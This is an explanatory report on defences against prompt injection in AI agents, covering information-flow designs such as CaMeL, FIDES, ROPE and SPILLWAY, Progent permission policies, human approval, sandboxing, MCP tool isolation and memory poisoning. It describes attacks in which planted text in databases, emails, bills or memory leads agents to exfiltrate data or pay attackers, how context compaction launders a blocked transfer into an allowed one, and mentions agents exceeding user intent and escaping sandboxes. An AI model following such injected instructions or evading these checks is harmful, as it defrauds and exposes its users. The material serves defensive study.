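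Some tasks require the planner to use information from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues give the example of checking three emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar event if there is one. FIDES restricts the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. That answer carries one bit of information, which is too little to hold an injected instruction, so the policy can allow it to reach the planner. An answer chosen from $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits.

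A hostile email can still force a false "yes", so the operator has to consider what the worst possible answer would trigger. A false "yes" about a meeting request adds an unwanted calendar entry. If the question is whether a supplier has changed banks, a "yes" should only alert the finance team.

### What the separation costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% without a defence. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

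Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the same benchmark, mainly with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none once they enforced the policies. They found the following completion rates when there was no attack:

| Type of task | No defence | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
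| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

The third column shows how much work an agent loses when its whole context becomes untrusted after it reads one item. FIDES recovered some of that loss, but was still 34 percentage points below the undefended agent on average. It did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks because many travel tools could already run in an untrusted context, so the variables made the tasks harder without any benefit. GPT-4o also used the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

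The policies are meant to cause many of the other failures. Several banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the defence is designed to prevent. Costa and colleagues found that the agent must see the data before it can decide what to do next in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks, compared with 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks.

The seven-point loss reported for CaMeL is a poor guide for agents whose work is hard to plan in advance. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark that requires agents to change their plans as they learn more. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. It lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across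 five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Better models seem to write better plans, which should reduce this drawback over time. But even a perfect planner cannot prepare for every need that only a tool's results reveal. Developers also have to document the format of each tool's output, because the planner needs that format before it sees any output.

### When agents pass messages to each other

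Companies increasingly divide work among several specialised agents and one that coordinates them. Protecting each agent separately with CaMeL does not protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well.

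The first two agents kept to their plans. The coordinator then put the summary into a message asking the notification agent to send it. The notification agent received that message as its user's instruction, so its planning model treated the planted text as trusted. It wrote a program that sent the summary to Julie and also emailed the data to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because the untrusted text became trusted by passing from one agent to another.

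The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's planner can read, and data, which the planner can refer to only by variable name. The interpreter blocks any message whose instructions depend on a tool's output. The data keeps its tags when it passes between agents.

Multi-CaMeL was tested on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separately defended agents used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

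Peters-Gill and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks. None succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the result for that model is little evidence of how well multi-CaMeL works. They also set no policies on the data, so their results show that multi-CaMeL protects the plan, but not that it would stop a forged account number. Multi-CaMeL also covers only hierarchies in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent. Agents that share a memory or talk as equals would need further rules.

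### Checking origins without fixing the plan

Recent designs try to recover lost function by letting the agent read everything and change its plan, while restricting the sources of the values it acts on. Ma and colleagues' ROPE works in four steps:

1. When setting up the system, the operator lists every tool that changes something, along with the arguments through which an attacker could do harm, such as the payee of a transfer. Each argument gets a default rule about where its value may come from.
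2. For each task, a language model reads the user's request, along with other trusted information but no retrieved text, and adjusts the rules to fit. If the user says that an address is in Alice's email, the rule can accept an address from Alice's authenticated messages.
3. As the agent works, software records the origin of each text from the platform's own metadata, such as the verified sender. It ignores what the text claims about itself.
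4. Before a tool changes anything, software checks that each protected value appears in full in an accepted source.

The sources the check accepts can include the user's request, an authenticated source the user named, and protected fields in the user's own records. Rewording a hostile email does not change whether the check accepts a particular account number.

On AgentDyn, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of its tasks with ROPE and 46.7% with no defence. ROPE cut the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%. With DRIFT, the best of the other strong defences, the agent completed 18.3% of its tasks. Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE against an automated attacker that revised its injections in response to the running defence. The attacker gained almost nothing by doing so, which makes the result more convincing than a static test alone.

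ROPE would let the accounts assistant pay a supplier at the account already in the ledger, and would refuse an account number found only in an email. But if the assistant can copy a forged number from an email into the ledger, every later payment to that supplier will use it, because ROPE accepts account numbers from the ledger. Ma and colleagues prove that the records stay trustworthy if each write to them meets a rule at least as strict as the rules for later uses of the same field. The company therefore has to protect bank details when the assistant edits a record as well as when it makes a payment.

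The quality of the model that sets the rules also matters. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. When they replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash, which relaxed the default rules far more often, the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. Forbidding any relaxation of the defaults reduced the rate to zero, but the agent then completed only 15% to 18.3% of its tasks with the cheaper models.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) checks where a destination came from instead of having a model set rules for each task. Tools usually return structured data, with an email's sender in one field and its body in another. SPILLWAY generally accepts a destination if the user named it or if a tool returned it in a field meant for identities, and refuses one that appears only in free text. It also deletes passages that match fixed patterns before the agent reads them. One pattern is a claim that a payee's account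 has changed, which the fraudulent supplier's email contains. If unusual wording gets past the pattern, SPILLWAY should still refuse the account number because it appears only in free text.

A second model can approve some refused calls, but not if the destination was in a deleted passage. This restriction was needed because, without the deletion step, the second model approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to "pay the bill".

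In a comparison on seven groups of tasks, SPILLWAY let no attack send anything to a destination the user had not named. It completed more tasks than ROPE in every group, and ROPE let attacks through in three groups. Lim and colleagues, who designed SPILLWAY, ran the comparison and did not count attacks that send harmful content to a legitimate recipient. SPILLWAY's guarantee also assumes that attackers can write only in free-text fields. A fraudster who sends an email from their own address also supplies the sender field, so the assistant might still be able to reply to them.

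### Where separation does not help

Some tasks require the agent to act on details that appear only in untrusted text. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, a user asks an agent to download an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions in the bill, which is the only place the payee's account number appears. ROPE refuses the genuine number because it comes from the bill, just as it would refuse a forged one, so the bill goes unpaid. ROPE had refused a call in 96 of the tasks that failed without any attack, and 83 of those were of this kind.

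Ma and colleagues reply that users can make their requests more specific, and that platforms could authenticate more of the content they carry. Using a language model to guess the user's intent would put a model back into the check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept the loss more openly, since they intend their patterns for agents that do a limited job. A finance team probably wants an agent to refuse a payment to a new account, but such refusals would seriously limit an assistant whose main job is to act on incoming mail.

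These designs also cannot ensure that a summary is accurate. The quarantined model still reads the hostile text, and an email could make it return an empty or misleading summary without changing any step of the plan. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require a call's arguments to be trusted too, but the agent could then no longer send anyone a summary of outside mail. Of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in Ma and colleagues' tests, 23 did harm through the agent's answer to the user and another 21 through content sent to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague. Someone who approves changes to bank details should therefore check the original email and the existing record rather than rely on the assistant's account of them.

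Every design in this group depends on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues argue that the whole scheme rests on how the first label is assigned, and that its designers have left this step vague. If a user pastes a stranger's email into a request, the email gets the same level of trust as the user. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users also have to write and maintain the policies. This worries Willison, who still finds Amazon's permission system hard to master despite about two decades of experience in application security.

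Indirect leaks also remain possible. FIDES controls only direct flows of data, because Costa and colleagues judged that the restrictions needed to stop indirect ones would make agents much less useful. Garby and colleagues criticise CaMeL because its interpreter misses some indirect dependencies and its retry mechanism can leak data. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept the first criticism, which also applies to multi-CaMeL, and leave the fault for later work. Multi-CaMeL avoids the retry leak because it does not retry failed runs.

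### Use in products

Microsoft announced in May 2026 that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). A developer labels the data that each tool returns and marks the tools that must not run on untrusted input. By default, the framework puts untrusted results in variables and has a quarantined model process them. If a tool call breaks a policy, the framework can block the call or ask a person to approve it.

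GitHub's command-line coding assistant, Copilot CLI, also has experimental support for data labels, but users have to switch it on. GitHub's MCP server can label files and issues from public repositories as untrusted, and those from private repositories as trusted but confidential. Microsoft notes that Copilot CLI does not yet cover every tool or support labels from other MCP servers.

Agent Framework treats any tool the developer forgets to label as trusted and public, which is the less safe default. Microsoft has asked developers whether to reverse it. A company could build the accounts assistant on the framework now, but it would have to label its mail and accounting tools itself. If it missed the tool that reads supplier email, the framework would treat a fraudster's message as trusted.

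## Checking each tool call against a permission policy

A company that has not labelled its data can still limit what its agent does. Before each tool call, ordinary software can check the call against a written policy and refuse anything the policy does not allow. Least privilege is the rule that each component should have only the access its current task needs, and this check applies that rule to one action at a time. The accounts assistant must be able to pay suppliers, but on a given morning it only needs to pay particular suppliers particular amounts.

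### The reference monitor

The idea comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) warned that a malicious user could take over such a machine because manufacturers had designed its controls to contain accidents. Every known attempt by a test team to break into such a machine had succeeded. Anderson wrote that even a failed attempt would show only that the machine's security was unknown.

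Engineers call the remedy a reference monitor, a check that stands between programs and whatever they want to use. Narisetty and colleagues apply its three classic conditions to agents:

1. Always invoked: every tool call passes through the monitor and has no other route to a downstream system.
2. Tamper-proof: neither the agent nor anyone who influences it can alter the monitor or its policy.
3. Small enough to verify: people can examine all of the code and satisfy themselves that it works.

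A language model cannot meet the third condition, since nobody can read through its parameters and predict every answer.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out general design principles for such controls. One of them, complete mediation, matches the first condition: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority" (quoted in *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*). Another is least privilege, which a monitor also needs because checking every call achieves little if the policy allows too much.

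### How Progent decides on a call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a monitor of this kind for agents. A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as the recipient of an email. When the agent issues a tool call, the software proceeds as follows:

1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the "forbid" rules first, and blocks the call if the arguments meet the conditions of any of them.
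3. It then tests the "allow" rules, and runs the call unchanged if one of them matches.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.
5. After blocking a call, it follows a fallback: it stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error message. By default the message gives the reason and tells the agent to continue the user's task another way.

No model takes part in these steps, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result, however persuasive the email was. According to an O'Reilly article, this works only because a tool call has a fixed structure. That structure lets software compare an amount with a limit, for example. If the agent only wrote a sentence asking somebody to approve an invoice, another model would have to interpret it, and an attacker could fool that model too.

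Developers can add Progent to an agent's code, or users can run it as a proxy, a separate program that relays calls between an unmodified agent and its tools. The proxy cannot check tools built into the agent, because their calls never reach it, so it fails the first condition for those tools. This is one reason why it is hard to secure a system by adding controls afterwards, which Anderson thought had little chance of working. Adding Progent to the agent's code takes a few lines and covers the built-in tools.

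### A policy for the accounts assistant

Written in plain words, a first policy for the accounts assistant might look like this:

```
allow    read_email
allow    read_invoice
allow    schedule_payment   if the account is on file for this supplier
                            and the amount is at most £5,000
ask      schedule_payment   if the account is on file for this supplier
                            and the amount is over £5,000
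forbid   update_supplier    if the change affects bank details
refuse   everything else
```

In Progent, "ask" would be a "forbid" rule whose fallback sends the call to a person. The O'Reilly article gives a similar policy for a procurement agent, with a list of approved vendors, a $50,000 upper limit and human approval above $10,000.

Progent's conditions compare arguments with fixed values, lists or text patterns and cannot look anything up in a ledger, so the company would have to supply a current list of accounts on file. A safer alternative would be to redesign the payment tool to accept only a supplier's name and an amount, and let the accounting system fill in the account, because the assistant could not then enter an account number.

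The policy deals with some attempts much better than others:

| What the assistant tries to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace a supplier's bank details | Blocked |
| Pay an account number found in an email | Blocked |
| Pay £20,000 to a supplier on file | Referred to a person |
| Pay a false £4,000 invoice from an approved supplier | Paid |
| Pay ten such invoices in one day | Paid |
| Give the finance team a misleading summary | Not checked |

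The false invoice gets through because the payment looks like any other. The money goes to the supplier's real account, so an outsider gains little, but a dishonest supplier would profit. The software could catch it only by comparing the invoice with the company's own records of what it ordered and received. Shi, He and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope because the attacks use only the permissions that the task requires. A policy on tool calls also made little difference in the task-tampering tests by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues when the agent called the right tool with a wrong value.

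The ten invoices get through because each rule checks only one call at a time. A per-payment limit does not cap the day's total, so the accounting system needs a separate daily limit.

The last line of the policy also stops the assistant from answering suppliers or updating a postal address. The company would probably add rules allowing both, but each rule needs thought. For example, if staff confirm new bank details by calling the number on file, the assistant should not be able to change that number either.

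### Letting a model write the rules

A fixed policy has to allow everything the assistant might ever need, which is more than any one task requires. Writing separate rules by hand for every request is impractical, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent's manual policies as error-prone. Progent can instead have a language model draft the policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside text.

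It isn't always clear from a user's request which permissions an agent will need. In one example from Shi, He and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows the agent only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to Slack, so the agent needs permission to read mail and post to Slack. One of the emails it then reads contains an injection telling it to forward the inbox to a stranger, so the legitimate and malicious requests for more permission both reach the agent as email text.

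Progent handles this by separating changes that remove permissions from changes that add them. Let $A(P)$ be the set of all tool calls that policy $P$ allows. The software accepts a new policy $P'$ automatically only if

$$
A(P') \subseteq A(P)
$$

A solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all be true at once, searches for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If it finds one, the change expands permissions and needs approval. A hostile email may mislead the model that drafts the policy, but the model cannot add permissions without that approval.

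The protection then depends on who approves expansions of the policy. An operator can have the software deny them all, approve them all, apply separate rules for each tool, or ask a person. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to loosen the policy, and automatic approval would let the looser policy take effect.

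A vague request also produces a loose policy. If a model is asked to deal with the morning's supplier mail, it might reasonably include permission to edit supplier records. Progent therefore lets an organisation set fixed rules that take priority over anything a model drafts. The ban on changing bank details should be a fixed rule, but the permission to pay should not, because a fixed "allow" rule also takes priority and would let the assistant make payments even when its task was only to summarise mail.

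### Results for Progent

Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates allowed, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

The agent completed about as many tasks as before. Automatic approval of updates, meant to simulate a careless user, still did better than no updates, probably because most updates narrow the policy and only 6% expanded it. Three adaptive attacks on the model that writes the policy raised the success rate only slightly.

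For the 0% result, Shi, He and colleagues assumed an unusually good reviewer who would never grant unrestricted use of a payment tool and would always reject a malicious address. They also left out two attacks that persuade an AI travel agent to choose a different hotel, because Progent does not try to stop those.

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues, who work for the security company LaunchSafe, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They ran everything three times and added an adaptive attack of their own, which presented the harmful action as a routine step that already had approval. These are the average attack success rates:

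| Type of task | No defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%. Banking tasks were unaffected, but completion on Slack and office tasks fell by about half. The defended agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, mostly to write and update policies.

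The experiment provides little evidence of how Progent would withstand a determined attacker. The office tasks provide none, because no attack on them succeeded even without a defence. The remaining comparison covers eight user tasks in banking and eight in Slack. The adaptive attack was less successful on average than the ordinary one, which suggests it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think that disguising the harmful action as routine may have made the agent less likely to carry it out. They did not test an attack optimised with access to the model's internals, or one that uses only permitted actions, like the false invoice.

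The loss of function is also uncertain, because the small model wrote the policies as well. A better model might have written policies that blocked fewer legitimate calls, as GPT-4o apparently did in the original test. The experiment does show that the original result was not specific to GPT-4o.

### Why the check belongs at every call

Some systems check an agent's permissions when it starts and then reuse the result. In Five Eyes guidance led by the Australian agency ASD's ACSC, the agencies warn that an attacker can exploit such a stale "allow" decision. In their hypothetical example, a customer-support agent gets broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling add-on, and the agent keeps using its stored permissions for account changes that should require a fresh check. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend a central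 service that verifies identity and permission for each request.

A legitimate change can cause the same problem. Suppose the accounts assistant starts work at nine, and at ten the finance team suspends a supplier after a suspicious phone call. If the software still uses the nine o'clock list at eleven, it will approve a payment to that supplier.

Checking each call also lets software apply the integrity rule, which reduces an agent's rights to those of the least trusted party whose text it has read. Once the assistant has opened a supplier's email, the software could switch to a stricter policy. The switch only removes permissions, so it would not need anyone's approval.

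To do this, the software has to track whose text each tool returned, which Progent does not do. Narisetty and colleagues suggest a monitor that would. This is difficult because the text passes through the model before the next tool call, and software outside the model cannot determine which sentence led to which argument. The monitor would have to treat everything the agent has read as something that could have influenced everything it does next, which is safe but restrictive.

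### What happens when the harness compresses a conversation

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the harness has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. Fei, Fei and colleagues showed in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (November 2026) that compaction can undo a policy based on the user's request. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. Software that treats the latest user message as the user's request then mistakes the summary for that request.

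Progent normally drafts a policy once per session. Fei and colleagues had it draft a new one for each request, because an agent completed only 7 of 60 second tasks when its policy was fixed at the first request, and 41 of 60 otherwise. In one example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer. The agent's history is then compacted into a summary that lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent drafts a new policy from that summary which permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker, and the monitor enforces it as designed.

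When a small model wrote the summaries, attacks succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 of 100 without it. Two stronger models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, handled hostile instructions better, marking the attacker's details as suspect in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept them. But they rarely marked false information that contained no instruction.

One test closely resembles the fraud against the accounts assistant. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which states a different account number as a plain fact. After the conversation is compacted into a summary, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. When GPT-4o drafted the policy from the summary, the policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases. For GPT-5.5, the figure was 59%. Neither model's policy ever allowed that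 payment when the model drafted it from the user's own words.

Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries cannot fully solve this. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a policy accepts an account number from a legitimate record, and $p_A$ the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's forgery. For any system that sees only the text, and not who wrote it,

$$
p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)
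$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between texts containing legitimate records and texts containing forged ones. It ranges from 0, when the two are indistinguishable, to 1, when they can always be told apart. If a forged record looks exactly like a real one, the system must accept both equally often.

Under the remedy, the agent still reads the summary, but the policy writer receives only the user's messages. The software tags these messages cryptographically when they arrive and copies them word for word through each compaction. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the software installs an empty policy, which allows nothing. An attacker may therefore be able to stop the agent from working, but cannot choose what the policy permits.

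No attack succeeded in 40 attacked test runs while the agent read the summary. The checks took less than half a millisecond per request. Fei and colleagues replayed recorded sessions, so the method still needs a trial in a working product. A harness doesn't need the tags if it keeps the user's messages in a store that the agent cannot write to.

OpenAI made a related change in October 2026. Codex has a reviewer called Guardian that compares actions with what the user authorised, and it now attributes summaries to the assistant rather than the user.

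Neither change helps if the user lets the document supply the account number, for instance by asking the agent to make whatever change the supplier requests. A fixed company rule against changing bank details still applies, because it does not depend on what the user asks for.

### Which actions need a person

Some calls are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid. Saltzer and Schroeder used "prescript" to mean a rule that somebody must follow before gaining access, so that a person has a chance to judge whether the access is necessary.

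The Five Eyes agencies want a system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when human approval is needed. An agent that made this decision could be persuaded that a payment was routine. The agencies advise classifying actions by their likely impact and how easily they could be reversed. Their examples of actions that need approval include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also want a person to review requests to delete logs before they are carried out.

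The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. But several agents that read the same hostile email may all make the same mistake. The O'Reilly article argues that any check by a second model brings back the weakness it was meant to remove.

### How often people just approve

Human approval works only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests.

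Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful with their employer's money. Even so, a refusal rate near 5% is far below that of the perfect reviewer in the Progent test.

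One response is to ask people for approval less often. A policy can settle most calls without involving anybody, and Progent would have referred only 6% of its updates to a person. Another response is to ask them about larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users must have rejected plans out of taste rather than caution, but the rejections at least suggest that people read the plans.

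Anthropic has responded by letting the classifier in auto mode replace most approvals. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and its classifier judges each action that simpler rules have not already allowed. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six commands that it would have allowed, so combining their refusals with the classifier's would have blocked just under 90%.

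Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier designed to avoid the weakness of using a second model. Like the one Google DeepMind tried, this classifier does not read tool results. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's explanations, so those cannot influence its decision either. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person.

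An early version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be considerably higher or lower. In most of the missed cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

The classifier could also approve a fraudulent change of bank details, as Google DeepMind's could, because it has no information about where the account number came from. Anthropic accepts this loss of information but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

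A change of bank details is a good candidate for human approval because it is rare. The finance team might see a few requests a month, too few for staff to get into the habit of approving them without checking.

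## Isolating agents, memory and networks

A permission policy can fail because somebody wrote a rule too loosely, left out a tool or approved a dangerous request. Segmentation limits the damage by dividing agents, data and networks into separate zones, so that a compromise in one does not give an attacker access to the others.

In the support-ticket scenario from the Five Eyes guidance led by ASD's ACSC, stale permissions exposed only the ticket agent's own functions. The attacker reached the billing and refund agents because they ran in the same poorly segmented environment. The agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains and preventing them from writing to their own logs.

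OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious result it can produce before an independent decision is needed. For the undivided accounts assistant, that is a payment to a fraudster.

### The process and its files

The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces a sandbox's limits, because programs have to go through it to open a file or a connection. The wording of an email doesn't affect whether the kernel allows either one.

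*Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) states the guarantees of one such sandbox. If $P$ is the agent's program and everything it starts, $W$ is its working folder and $R$ is a set of read-only locations, then

$$
\text{writes}(P)\subseteq W,\qquad \text{reads}(P)\subseteq W\cup R,\qquad \text{net}(P)=\varnothing
$$

The program can change files only in $W$, read files only in $W$ and $R$, and cannot use the network. The sandbox still allows its output and the contents of $W$ to leave, so whoever uses them has to treat both as untrusted.

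A container gives a program its own view of the file system but shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine isolates the program more strongly because it runs its own kernel. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that run each task in a fresh cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files, so that one run cannot contaminate another. Process-level sandboxes can start very quickly, and *Sandlock* (2026) reports a start-up overhead of about five milliseconds in a preliminary evaluation.

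Coding agents vary widely in the isolation they provide. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, found that Codex isolates files and network access through the operating system. Claude Code offers similar isolation, but users have to switch it on. OpenCode has no sandbox and relies on permission rules. Codex also keeps a few sensitive folders read-only, even when they are inside a folder the agent may change.

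A sandbox often covers less than its owner thinks. *SaltBench* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers sandboxed an agent's shell and everything it ran, and blocked access to stored credentials. However, the harness's own file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, which the researchers confirmed with a planted test file. They also found that one of their checking programs had been running without the sandbox its documentation described. No agent appears to have exploited the first gap, but the researchers warn that a lack of exploitation does not show that protection was in place. They now test the sandbox before an experiment starts.

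Agents can make the same mistake. In one test in *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, an agent ran a suspicious program on copies of the user's files. The program could still write to the real workspace and left ten junk files there, outside the copies that the agent inspected. In another run, the agent confined the program to a separate file system, found the junk files inside it and rejected the program.

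Even a complete sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access its job requires. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar points out that an agent with legitimate access to both secrets and the internet can leak the secrets from inside its sandbox. McKerchar also notes that agents have escaped from sandboxes, and prefers cloud environments to local ones because their separation is stronger.

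### The network zone

UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, compares several defences against a code contribution designed to make an agent upload the user's private key. Restoring an earlier version of the files doesn't help, because the key has already been uploaded. A file sandbox can stop the agent from reading the key, and a network sandbox can stop the upload.

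The operating system can deny a process all network access, or firewalls can limit it to a few named services. The part of the accounts assistant that reads mail needs to reach the mail server and the model provider, but not the accounting system. If it has no route to the accounting system, a hostile email cannot make it edit the ledger directly, even if its permissions would allow it.

This boundary fails when two zones share a resource. At Cline, the agent that sorted problem reports shared temporary storage with the release process. A permitted connection can also carry a harmful request. If the mail-reading zone could contact the accounting system to look up invoices, an ordinary firewall might also let through a request to change bank details. Giving that zone a read-only copy of the invoice list would remove the need for the connection.

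### The tool server

Agents reach many downstream systems through MCP servers, the programs that offer tools and carry out calls to them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) proposes running each server in a container or virtual machine, where it can write only to designated folders and contact only approved addresses. The server inherits no credentials from the host computer, so a compromised calendar tool cannot obtain the key to the payment service.

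Tool calls and their results must still cross this boundary. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a compromised tool is a source of malicious code and also a route for prompt injection, because its results go directly into the model's context. A container limits what the server can do to the machine, but the server's replies can still contain injected instructions.

Agents increasingly use tools that can modify outside systems, which raises the risk of harm. Such tools grew from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026, according to an analysis of 177,436 published tools cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026). *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined 2,562 MCP applications and called for stronger isolation.

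Many servers are also poorly protected. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 live servers that anyone could reach over the internet and led to 68 registered vulnerabilities. An earlier scan of 7,973 such servers found that most lacked credentials for OAuth, a standard way of granting limited access. These figures measure exposure rather than successful attacks, and servers inside company networks may be better protected.

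A tool registry lists the tools that a company has vetted, and the harness blocks the rest. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise approving specific versions and checking them regularly. Attackers may publish tools under names that resemble legitimate ones, and agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so the agencies also want plain, standardised descriptions. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers maintain directories of vetted tools but let customers add others. Customers can test an unlisted tool in a sandbox, without real data, before adding it.

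Approving a tool once is not enough. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector write, and advises blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it. McKerchar would stop agents from installing tools on their own and have them submit requests for a person to approve. Vetting also cannot guarantee that a tool's output is harmless. The instructions that Alibaba Cloud sent to a developer's agent came through the company's official tool.

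### Memory between sessions

An agent normally starts a new session without the text it read in the last one. Memory systems deliberately weaken that separation by saving facts, preferences and summaries for later use. Memory poisoning occurs when an attacker gets false information or instructions into that store. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user wants copies of outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the false preference might leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

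Yang and colleagues tested five open-source memory systems on sequences of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. They added hostile text to one tool result in the first session and did nothing further. They counted the sequences in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session. For a second round, a model revised the hostile text to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Sequences affected, ordinary text | Sequences affected, revised text |
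|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% |

Four of the systems stored some form of the ordinary text in nearly every run. Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each session, stored it in 61% of runs. A-MEM and Memora retrieved the hostile text in more than 80% of later tasks, while Graphiti, which returns brief facts about relationships instead of the original passages, retrieved it in 33%. The agent acted on the ordinary text in at most about a quarter of the tasks where it reappeared.

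The hostile text also spread when an agent acted on it, because the memory system could save a record of that action, which later served as a precedent. This happened to some degree in all five systems, so deleting the original entry may not remove the attack.

A long history of harmless conversations made the attack less effective because more memories competed for retrieval. With about 50 earlier conversations in the store, Letta's agent never carried out the attacker's goal in a later session, but Memora's still did in 45% of sequences. Yang and colleagues tested no defences.

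The defences that others have tested are incomplete. *MemPoison* (2026) found that filters on new memory entries mainly catch those that are harmful on their own, and are much less effective against entries that become harmful only in combination or in particular situations. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) adds that saving and retrieving more information helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities.

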